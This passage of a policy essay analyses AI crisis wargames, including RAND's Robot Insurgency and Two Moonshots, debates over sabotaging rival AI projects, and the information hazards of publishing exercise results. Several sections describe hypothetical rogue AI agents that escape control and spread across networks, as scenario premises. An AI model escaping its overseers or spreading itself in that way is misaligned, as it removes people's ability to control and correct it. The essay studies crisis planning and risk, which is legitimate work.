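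Even a detailed product may be too crude to help anyone carry out a strike. An option such as "disable the servers that host the agents" leaves out where the servers are, how to get into them and what else would stop working, and most of the work of a strike is in settling those details. Playing out a strike may also discourage people from attempting one. Proud Prophet, an American wargame of 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked the participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that anyone could control nuclear escalation. But a single game is weak evidence, and players who win easily may well become more willing to strike.

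The point about crudeness also applies much more strongly to outsiders than to sponsors. A government with its own cyber forces can fill in the missing details, but it may lack an option that senior people from several departments have already discussed and accepted. An exercise can supply that, as RAND's 1995 series did for a defensive idea.

Another objection is that attackers don't need what an exercise produces. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024) notes that in research on manipulation, people without scruples can already try any strategy they like, while people who want to build defences generally cannot experiment on the public. If the same is true of AI attacks, an exercise mostly informs defenders, who were behind. Similarly, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that keeping American work on the bomb secret offered no adequate defence, because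 competent scientists throughout the world already knew the principal findings behind it.

This argument is persuasive for general knowledge but less so for the weaknesses of a particular country. In the three European exercises, national agencies lacked a baseline assessment of critical infrastructure. A government would learn something new from such an assessment, and an attacker might too. A sponsor always has access to the options an exercise produces, but its own military planners may already have drawn them up.

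Finally, the protection may outweigh the added harm. Knowing about a weakness is of little use to an attacker once somebody repairs it, so a report that prompts the repair can remove the danger it creates. But a public report on a weakness that nobody repairs, such as the one Manchester's police left in place before the Arena bombing, would inform attackers without protecting anyone.

Organisers have no agreed method for weighing an exercise's benefits against its risks. Even the life sciences, where people have worked on the problem for much longer, have no international standard for analysing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

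### A calculation with invented numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows which judgements matter most. Suppose an institute is deciding whether to publish an exercise's list of weaknesses. Let $D$ be the harm that publication would avert by prompting repairs, $p$ the chance that somebody misuses the list, $k$ the chance that the misuser would have known its contents anyway, and $H$ the harm the misuse would cause. Publication makes things worse only if the misuser would not otherwise have known, so it passes the test if

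$$D > p(1-k)H$$

All the numbers here are invented. Take $D = 10$, $p = 0.05$ and $H = 1{,}000$, with $D$ and $H$ in the same units of harm. If $k$ is 0.9, the expected cost of publishing is $0.05 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 5$, which is less than 10, and publication passes. If $k$ is 0.5, the cost is 25 and publication fails. The break-even point is

$$k^{*} = 1 - \frac{D}{pH} = 1 - \frac{10}{50} = 0.8$$

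Two people can therefore reach opposite decisions even if they disagree only about what attackers already know. They are unlikely to settle the disagreement with evidence, because attackers rarely publish what they know.

$D$ is also easy to overstate, because it should include only the protection that would be unavailable without publication. If the institute could avert 8 of the 10 units of harm by sending the list privately to the operators of the vulnerable systems, publication would avert only 2 more. This is less than the 5 units of harm it would cause, so publication would do more harm than good even with $k$ at 0.9.

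Averages can mislead in the other direction, because the attackers who could do the most damage may also be the best informed. Suppose the 0.05 chance of misuse has two parts:

| Misuser (invented) | Chance of misuse, $p$ | Chance of knowing anyway, $k$ | Harm, $H$ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable state | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4,000 | 2 |
| Amateur gang | 0.04 | 0.30 | 250 | 7 |

The total cost is 9, so publication just passes. Averaging the two misusers first, weighting each by its chance of misuse, would give $H = 1{,}000$ and $k = 0.43$. With those averages, the formula gives a cost of 28.5, which clearly fails. An organiser should therefore calculate the cost for each kind of misuser separately and add the results.

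None of this covers misuse by the sponsor, who has the list whether or not anyone publishes it. For that risk, the decision is whether to hold the exercise at all, or whether to let players develop strike options in it. The same formula can be used if $D$ is redefined as the protection gained from that choice and $k$ as the chance that the sponsor's own planners would have come up with the option anyway.

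### Hard cases

Suppose that in an exercise, hostile AI agents are running on servers in a rival country, and the players plan to stop them by disabling the data centres that host them. A government could carry out the same plan, unchanged, when there were no hostile agents, and it would then be a first strike on the rival's AI industry. The plan is therefore dual-use, even if the players only wanted to stop the agents.

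The answer could change if the plan were instead to give the rival's own operators the evidence and ask them to switch off the machines. Such a plan is of little use for a strike, because the rival can refuse. The no-regret rule that Mengesha and colleagues describe would probably favour this plan too, since measures that do severe damage get no credit under it.

Retaliation is harder to classify because governments often regard the threat of it as protective. A prepared plan can make the threat more credible, which may deter an attack. However, Harris and colleagues point out that deterrence and reprisal are much less effective when it is hard to establish who attacked, as with biological and cyber weapons. In Robot Insurgency, a government that struck China after the first briefing would have hit the wrong target. A retaliation plan that could go wrong so easily meets the definition, even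 if a government could sometimes justify using it. A wargame held purely to choose targets for an attack the sponsor already wants does not meet it, because it is attack planning with no protective purpose.

Lists of gaps vary widely in how much they would help an attacker. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline for AI emergencies, but learning that a government lacks one would help an attacker very little. A finding that a named water company cannot run its pumps by hand is clearly dual-use, because it gives an attacker a target and a reason to choose it. The classification can also change. Once the company has installed and tested manual controls, it could publish the old finding with much less risk, and other water companies might learn from it.

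## Planning retaliation and pre-emption in AI crisis games

In the published accounts of AI crisis games, players consider mobilising against China, look for ways to retaliate against AI agents that have escaped control and, in longer games, use force against a country that is about to win the race to advanced AI. They also ask for cooperation with China, sometimes within the same two hours. Whether they favour force or cooperation depends largely on factual beliefs that they can't check during the game.

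### Whom to blame in Robot Insurgency

About a third of the 50 participants in RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency were current or former US officials. In two of the runs, current or former senior government officials played roles they knew from experience.

The first turn involved an unattributed cyberattack. In Smith and colleagues' outline of the turn, the government considers military options against any state that seems to be implicated, so participants didn't have to think of striking back themselves. In every run they argued about attribution, and the response they wanted depended on who they thought was responsible.

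| Suspected attacker | Response participants wanted | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, so as to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Necessary partner |

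Participants thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely against a rogue AI. Once the second turn revealed that AI agents were responsible, a government that had mobilised against China in the first week would have needed China's help.

The response to a Chinese attack on the American homeland combines retaliation with pre-emption, because the United States retaliates by moving first somewhere else, where China has not yet acted. If the attribution is wrong, the United States has started a second confrontation unrelated to the first.

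Participants also said that fear and uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. But they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government could prepare most of these measures without planning to attack anyone.

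In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agent, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. Smith and colleagues therefore list a means of counterattack among the seven capabilities that participants wanted, and rules of engagement for such threats among the five playbooks.

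This is an offensive capability that people requested for a protective reason, and it would work just as well on an ordinary data centre abroad. But "use an electromagnetic pulse" is far from a plan. Military planners knew about such weapons long before RAND ran the exercise, which added only the argument for using them against AI.

The four runs show that these options occur to experienced people, but Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants favoured each response.

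### The race in Two Moonshots

Nobody has attacked the United States in Two Moonshots, RAND's six-run scenario about rival Chinese and American bids for AGI. Any blow against the Chinese programme would therefore be pre-emptive. (Writers on the subject often call this a preventive attack, because the attacker fears a future shift in power rather than an imminent assault.)

Participants disagreed about what would happen if China reached AGI first. According to Predd and colleagues, their views determined how seriously they took options that might help American AI but destabilize the US–China security relationship. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with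 it.

Predd and colleagues write of actions to counter China's progress, which could range from export controls to sabotage, so "aggressive" need not mean violent here. Many of the suggestions they report were only about speeding up progress at home, for example by relaxing energy regulations or giving AI companies access to sensitive government data.

The wish to bypass procedures may matter more than any single option. Those procedures are slow partly because they let several departments object. A playbook that approved the shortcuts beforehand would remove some of those opportunities to object, even if the belief in a first-mover advantage was wrong.

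This belief was also hard to specify, because how much time participants thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. Someone who expects AGI only to match people might see a serious economic challenge, while someone who expects it to outstrip them quickly might see an emergency in the same intelligence reports. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. That would base at least part of the argument on evidence instead of definitions.

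According to the RAND paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first.

If that is right, an exercise could make an attack more likely without producing a plan, simply by convincing officials that AGI is close and that second place is dangerous. Import AI presents this as a dilemma over how much to tell policymakers about powerful AI. Telling them nothing is a poor solution, because they will form views on AI anyway, with less chance to examine them. RAND could test for this effect by asking participants what they think of first-mover advantage before and after an exercise.

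These ten runs are only part of the series. Girven also lists a scenario called Cyber Surprise, and players may well act differently in different crises.

### Force at the end of Intelligence Rising

Players of Intelligence Rising go further, because they can carry out an attack within the game and other players have to deal with the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually sided with their own governments, so the race became a contest between an American bloc and a Chinese bloc. The losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying "radically transformative AI", the game's term for its most powerful technology.

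Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that races "often" produced this result. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind "sometimes" resort to force. Neither word is strong evidence of how frequently this happened. The findings come from the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators, which an independent specialist collected through structured questions, and people tend to remember wars better than quiet negotiations.

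Players also used force earlier in the game, mostly over Taiwan, whose semiconductor industry supplies AI developers. This didn't settle the race. Disruption to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable. Cyberattacks were widespread, especially for espionage, and players very commonly stole trade secrets or AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. These results are discouraging for a government considering sabotage, because an attack on one part of the supply chain may delay a rival but leave it more hostile and still in possession of most of what it needs.

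The game's rules probably encourage a violent ending to some extent. In the version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues published in *Futures* in 2025, two teams play states and two play technology companies. All teams commit to their actions for a turn before learning the others' choices. Each may take only two policy actions per turn, and the game tracks their budgets and their soft, hard and cyber power. A team whose state is behind in AI but still has plenty of hard power has an obvious last move, which is to attack. The team also knows that the game is about to end, so it needn't worry much about the following decade.

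The game is meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks, and it starts them in a race. It can therefore show how a race might lead to war, but it is weak evidence that real races usually do.

Over the four years, the facilitators became much more concerned that fears about AI could lead to direct military conflict. This may partly reflect their own assumptions, since they also refereed the games. They also became more accepting of China "winning" the race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, and came to think that good outcomes almost always require coordination between competitors. They did not conclude that countries need better plans for attacking AI projects.

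Agreements were hard to reach in the games too. They usually needed high-level intervention, such as nationalisation or a partnership between government and companies, and deception was common even after the parties had signed. A realistic plan for cooperation would therefore need a way to check that the other side was keeping its word.

### How an option could become a plan

A two-hour discussion produces almost none of what a military plan needs, such as targets, forces and legal authority. At most, it produces an option that experienced people have accepted. How such an option would reach a real war plan can only be inferred from how the exercises work.

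Participants could approve a strike because organisers put it on a prepared list of options, as happened with a defensive idea in RAND's 1995 exercises on information warfare. If the list presents the strike as the work of the committee's fictional staff, nobody has to take responsibility for suggesting it, and participants may accept it only because the other options look worse. In Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues made small changes to the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion, and they plan to develop them more carefully for later runs. This is sensible research practice, but it would also refine any strike option on the list.

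The pressure to choose a drastic option comes partly from the scenario. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency because the possible harm is so large, although they acknowledge that nobody knows how this loss of control would happen. The fixed script adds to the pressure. The situation deteriorates in the second turn whether a group mobilised or waited for evidence, so a group that waited may reasonably conclude that waiting achieved nothing, even though the script ruled out any benefit from waiting.

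Nobody plays China in these exercises either. A participant can propose countering the Chinese programme and hear objections from whoever plays the Treasury, but no Chinese team will move its data centres, retaliate or offer a deal. The exercises therefore leave out the enemy's response to a strike, and an option can look less complicated than it would in a real crisis.

In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China and adapted its attacks to the American side's defenses. It began by disrupting the contractors that supply the US military. When the American side kept defending a wide range of systems, the agent switched to software that nobody was defending and tried to corrupt the data used to schedule cargo. A scripted opponent could have made the first attack, but it could not have searched for whatever the players left exposed.

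A live opponent doesn't guarantee restraint, though. Intelligence Rising has rival teams, and its players still go to war in the game. Rivals make the harmful consequences of an attack visible, but they also give players a team to try to beat.

Finally, participants can take ideas from an exercise back to work. For Robot Insurgency, RAND invited people from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community. The serving officials who came included political appointees, civil servants and several military officers. Some were responsible for making or carrying out their agencies' policy, so they could ask for a proper study of an idea from the exercise.

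RAND began this research on its own initiative and paid for it from its own income and gifts. No defence ministry commissioned it or received a private list of strike options. The government can still use the findings, because RAND publishes them and serving officials take part, but publication also lets outsiders object.

RAND wants the work to influence government, and it would be of little use otherwise. Girven describes the simulations as portable tools that agencies can use to test their assumptions and design interventions. In testimony on AGI, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) urged the United States to think through contingencies in advance and have plans ready. His examples were a loss of control and a technological surprise that puts China ahead. A plan for the first would probably be mostly protective. A plan for the second might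 include emergency funding, an offer of talks, an attack on Chinese data centres, or all three.

### Threatened sabotage as a strategy

The most developed case for attacking rival AI projects comes from a published strategy rather than a game. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would threaten a country's survival because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They expect states to sabotage any project that comes close, and they expect the threat of sabotage to deter every state from making a bid for dominance.

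Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter rivals' AI projects by threatening sabotage, from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical damage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument as a forecast that countries will launch cyberattacks on foreign AI data centres or even strike the computing and energy infrastructure behind them.

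RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr later went over their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The second is that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, particularly when there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The third is that a country has a reason to hurry if it expects superintelligence to let it block the attack that was supposed to deter it.

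Mazarr's deeper objection is that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, each side would instead be ready to attack first. Each would anxiously watch the other's AI projects for a danger sign that nobody had defined, and a misreading could start a war.

The feasibility objection is strongest against a campaign to destroy a whole country's AI industry. It is weaker against covert sabotage of a single training run, which the proposal also includes and which wouldn't require hitting hundreds of targets. The threshold objection applies to both. Two Moonshots offers some support for it, since participants could not agree on how much time they had without first settling what AGI was. A cabinet with the same disagreement would not know when to carry out its threat,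 and its rival would not know which actions would trigger it.

Some theoretical work suggests that sabotage may be tempting even though it leaves both countries worse off. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a mathematical model with no human players. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the model settles on mutual sabotage. Some invented payoffs show why, with the American payoff first in each pair:

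| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

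The RAND model then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is a little surprising, because in many textbook games repetition helps cooperation by letting each side punish the other later. A final extension adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI, which can create conditions for cooperation.

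The invented numbers can show this too. Suppose that every act of sabotage makes both countries cut corners on safety, at a cost of $c$ to each of them. If China holds back, the United States now prefers to hold back as well when

$$3 > 4 - c$$

If China sabotages, the United States prefers to hold back when

$$0 - c > 1 - 2c$$

Both conditions reduce to $c > 1$, and when that holds, each country does better by holding back no matter what the other does. The players of Two Moonshots divided in much the same way, with those who thought the shared danger was large favouring an understanding with China. But leaders act on the value of $c$ they believe in. If they think AI is safe and decisive, they have no reason to stop under this model.

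Mazarr prefers a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would back this up with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. Resilience includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to disable it in one strike, and preparing society to keep functioning during a disruption. He thinks this can work because superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single step will give either side absolute power.

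Mazarr relies heavily on that forecast and accepts that leaders might act rashly if they came to believe in a sudden threshold. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) depends less on any one forecast. Frelinger and Mueller also stress resilience, but they want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, rather than aim to win the race or slow it down.

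Exercise organisers can draw on detailed alternatives to a strike that already exist. A list of options that includes sabotage but leaves out mutual promises and dispersed data centres would misrepresent the choices open to a government.

### An experiment on escalation

If AI made leaders more aggressive, rehearsing AI crises would be more dangerous than rehearsing other crises. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports one of the few attempts to test something close to this. In early 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple.

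CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. Both received the same briefing, except that only one group was told how far Purple had built AI into its military and decision-making. Most exercises lack this kind of comparison group.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, with six each for diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. In the second, Purple hit an airfield and a naval base in the allied country, killing four of Green's advisers. In the third, Purple launched conventional strikes on targets that included Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. CSIS had scripted all of Purple's moves so that the crisis would escalate whatever the players did.

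The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose in the first round or in how forceful these were overall. They also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to hit, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear war. More than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, and none relied on military force alone. CSIS concludes that these results run against the view that AI inherently leads to escalation.

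In a less comforting result from the third round, players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes that left a way out of the crisis, while those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional response. The difference was statistically significant. The uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or hitting hard enough to make the other side stop. The first round had hinted at a similar pattern, with mid-level responses making up 60 per cent of choices in the uninformed group and 36 per cent in the informed one. Players used these responses partly to test Purple's strength and resolve.

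Neither result is very secure. If the 29 players split about evenly, the shares of the two groups choosing a given option would have to differ by more than about 35 percentage points before a standard test could tell the difference from chance. The experiment could therefore have missed quite a large effect. It also made at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI had no effect on any of them and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold:

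$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

The stronger response among uninformed players fits with Robot Insurgency, where uncertainty about the next attack pushed participants towards aggressive measures. In both cases, players responded more forcefully because they lacked information about an opponent. This makes a modest case for funding intelligence and attribution before new ways to strike.

The CSIS games cannot settle whether AI crisis exercises produce dangerous plans. They were about a territorial dispute between nuclear powers that use AI, and no AI system caused the crisis. Because Purple always escalated, players could not discover whether a milder response would have led it to de-escalate. CSIS also tested how people respond during a game, but an exercise might lead to a strike plan months later even if every player was cautious at the time.

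### Plans that hold a government back

A government without a contingency plan may still use force. If an unattributed attack kills people and the president wants options by evening, the armed forces may be the only department with any ready. A plan written before the crisis could make a mistaken attack less likely by setting out how much evidence the president should have before striking, whom to call in the rival capital and what to do in the meantime.

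Players asked for this kind of help in every run of Robot Insurgency. They wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up before a crisis so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger. They also wanted plans for starting international cooperation quickly, and better ways to establish who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was an accident. Unlike a list of targets, these preparations are of little use to a government that wants to attack first.

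Some requests are harder to classify. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted options for deterring states that might take advantage while the United States was dealing with a cyberattack. The purpose is defensive, but a deployment meant to discourage China from moving against Taiwan may need the same ships as one meant to strike first. The two differ largely in when the plan allows the ships to fire, and a few lines in an after-action report are unlikely to cover that.

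The cooperative requests can also fail where the aggressive ones succeed, because a back channel needs China's agreement and an agreement on AI needs both sides to trust it, while the United States can build a new weapon on its own. A government that works through an exercise's wish list may end up with most of the weapons and few of the agreements, even if the players valued both equally. Organisers could make this less likely by reporting the options as a package and identifying those that participants thought were safe only if the attribution was right.

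Neither Smith and colleagues nor CSIS mentions a real strike plan that came out of their games. This is only slightly reassuring, since a government would keep such a plan secret and might not record where the idea came from. Even if the plan became public, its source would be hard to trace, because the proposal to sabotage rival AI projects has been in print since 2025 and a planner could have taken it from there. Smith and colleagues do document a more direct link, in which players trying to stop a rogue AI asked for a weapon to use against it and RAND published the request as a possible area for investment.

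## What published exercises can give an attacker

Anyone can read RAND's after-action reports online, including people who want to cause the kind of crisis the reports describe. These readers never see the organisers' notes or hear the discussion, so the danger depends on what the organisers publish and how much of it is new to an attacker.

### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies the ways true information can cause harm. Three of his types apply to the information that exercises produce.

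A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an exercise report, such details are most likely to appear in the list of gaps, because a sponsor needs to know exactly where a weakness is to fix it.

An idea hazard is a risk that a general idea creates even without the details. Bostrom gives the example of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, an idea that may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Scenarios and option lists consist mostly of ideas, so they can pose this kind of hazard.

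An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Attackers have to work out which of the many ways to do harm would serve them best, and anyone who points to a few especially powerful ones saves them part of that search. Bostrom observes that this is awkward for defenders, because the better they focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. Exercise organisers can't avoid the problem altogether. They have to choose a subject, and running ten exercises on it shows that they take it seriously.

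A published list of capabilities that players wanted can also create a hazard. In Robot Insurgency, players looking for a way to attack a rogue AI suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons. Bostrom uses the same weapons as an example of research the United States might be wise not to pursue aggressively. The country relies so heavily on electronics that effective pulse weapons would help its enemies more than itself, and enemies tend to copy what they see or steal.

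Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of publishing. He warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea often backfire, because an enemy who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

### What Viral Uplift discloses

RAND's Viral Uplift exercises are a good test of these categories because their subject is so dangerous. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic. The players responding to it were senior officials, analysts and subject experts.

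Shenk and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally. The recommendations also depended on whether participants thought the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Participants also had to judge when an attack would justify escalation, what threats might deter one, and how much scientific and commercial progress they would give up for security. They wanted the government to monitor the spread of biological weapons and do more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

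Shenk and colleagues summarise the exercises without identifying a virus, an AI model or a laboratory method. The policy questions don't depend on these details, so readers lose very little without them. Starting with an accident also means the organisers don't have to explain how someone planned the release.

The general idea behind the scenario was already public. RAND's 2026 podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* reports that scientists showed earlier that year that AI models could design entirely new viruses, though these infected bacteria, not people. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a researcher's article in War on the Rocks, is more cautious. It argues that current tools can alter existing viruses but cannot invent one from nothing, and that attackers would still need access to the biological supply chain. If so, a malicious reader of Viral Uplift learns what to aim for but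 not how to do it.

Some people may already have the aim. The same commentary mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model to help them enhance pathogens or toxins. The cases don't establish what the users intended, but nothing suggests that they got the idea from an exercise.

The demand for better surveillance is harder to dismiss, because an attacker could infer from it that the United States might be slow to notice an outbreak. But that hint is vague, since it doesn't reveal which disease or which part of the country the existing systems would miss. The demand may not even reflect a weakness. Participants could have put surveillance first simply because it would help in almost any outbreak.

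In August 2026, RAND (2026) announced a report that proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that today's safeguards were "fragmented across companies, governments and countries" and not designed to work together. The measures include early warning, and RAND cautions that some of them will take years to build. Publicizing a weakness that takes years to fix is riskier than publicizing one that can be fixed quickly, because attackers have longer to exploit it. But keeping quiet might delay the fix, because governments seldom pay for a system without a public argument that they need it.

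A well-funded group without an intelligence service is the reader most likely to gain from learning that a warning system is slow. RAND's distinction between attackers helps to show why. A lone individual with few resources may be unable to get the necessary materials or information, and then slow surveillance doesn't help him. A state could get much further, but its intelligence service probably knows about the weakness already.

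Before Viral Uplift, another exercise had already drawn attention to the subject. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) published a report on a tabletop exercise about AI and the life sciences that it had run that year with the Munich Security Conference. It was their fifth joint exercise on biological threats for senior leaders from government, industry and civil society. Another report on a familiar danger probably draws less new attention to it than the first did.

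RAND describes its method openly, including the simulated Principals Committee, so readers can judge how much the results are worth. Attackers gain almost nothing from learning that cabinet members would meet in a crisis. RAND also peer-reviews its research reports for quality and objectivity. Checking for information hazards would require different criteria, because an accurate, objective finding can still help an attacker.

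### How players react under pressure

A rival may care more about what a government's leaders would do than about what the government lacks. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions of another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise. In the scenario, US intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can find and repair flaws in software. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the flaws they relied on disappear. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it.

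Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. Others suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it", although they had little reliable intelligence about the Chinese system and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed.

A third party that wanted the United States and China to fight might conclude from this that a well-timed attack with ambiguous evidence could provoke Washington into escalating against Beijing. Robot Insurgency also suggests this, because participants who suspected China of the attack wanted to treat it as an act of war. But this use of the reports is conjecture, and a Chinese official could just as well read them as a reason to be careful.

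Bostrom describes a related danger, that revealing how leaders would react in a crisis can weaken deterrence. States sometimes deter each other with threats that leave something to chance, such as starting a skirmish that could get out of hand, and these threats depend on uncertainty about the leaders' reactions. By this reasoning, a record of timid players would damage deterrence more than the Cyber Surprise results, which make American leaders look ready to take risks.

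RAND collects the kind of evidence that a rival would want. Girven writes that each run adds data on participants' discussions, decisions and "moments of hesitation". Publishing only the main schools of thought, without a transcript or a breakdown by office, keeps most of this data from outsiders. A rival could also read too much into the results, because the Cyber Surprise players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, only in some sessions, former senior officials, and none of them faced the consequences of their decisions.

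Some findings look more like advice. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players found hostile narratives succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the narratives were convincing. A propagandist might conclude that choosing the right audience matters more than polishing the message, though experienced propagandists presumably know this already. The finding is also weak evidence about real audiences, because the organisers wrote the campaign and nobody in the game had to persuade the American public.

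### Al-Qaeda's letter of 1999

There is documentary evidence that public warnings can influence attackers. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, about a book he was reading on chemical and biological weapons. After the fall of the Taliban, the Wall Street Journal recovered the computer containing the letter. *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, quotes al-Zawahiri as writing that al-Qaeda learned of the weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". He was referring to the enemy's frequent warnings that such weapons were easy to make from common materials.

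The following month, the two men started a chemical and biological weapons programme called al-Zabadi, or "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

This is an almost pure case of an attention hazard. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the enemy's influence. But the remark appears in a list of facts that he says the book emphasises, and it isn't clear how much of it is the book's argument and how much is his own recollection. The passage refers to warnings in general and doesn't mention an exercise.

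It also leaves open what al-Qaeda would have done without the warnings. Harmouch (2026) describes the group's longstanding ambition to acquire chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its leaders regarded acquiring them as an obligation, which Osama bin Laden called a religious duty, and the United States uncovered the group's ties with Pakistani nuclear scientists. The two accounts are compatible. A group that already wanted weapons of mass destruction may have turned to biological ones sooner because its enemies kept talking about them, but it would probably have considered them eventually.

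If the warnings made such weapons sound easy to make, they were misleading. In 2008, the RAND analyst John Parachini said in the Los Angeles Times article *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD* that al-Qaeda would have trouble assembling both the industrial infrastructure and the experts. But Raphael Perl, who worked on terrorism at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, thought the group either already had biological capabilities or was close to having them.

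Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes false claims about how easy an attack would be. Such a claim could still lead a group to start a weapons programme, though the group might then waste its money. Exercise organisers should take this risk seriously, because they may be tempted to hold officials' attention by making an attack look easier than it is.

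Dark Winter, a 2001 American exercise about a smallpox attack, could not have inspired al-Zawahiri's letter or the Yogurt programme, which came two years earlier. At most it could have reinforced an existing interest, and showing that it did would require evidence such as a document in which an attacker mentions it. The charge that an exercise exaggerated how smallpox would spread is a separate matter, because an exaggeration might lead officials to make poor decisions without helping an attacker.

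No published case seems to show an attacker using a report on an exercise. This is only somewhat reassuring, since attackers rarely explain where their ideas came from. Al-Zawahiri's remark became public only because journalists obtained an al-Qaeda computer.

### Publishing what is already public

Mengesha and colleagues defend publishing their list of capabilities that governments need in an AI crisis. They argue that all their scenarios come from published sources, that the list describes government functions rather than methods of attack, and that an adversary studying a state's capacity could infer the gaps anyway.

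The point about published sources is a good answer to the worry that the library gives attackers new ideas, but not to the worry that it directs their attention to the most harmful ones. The team kept the most severe scenario for each combination of features, so the library is a selection of bad outcomes across four kinds of threat, which could shorten an attacker's search.

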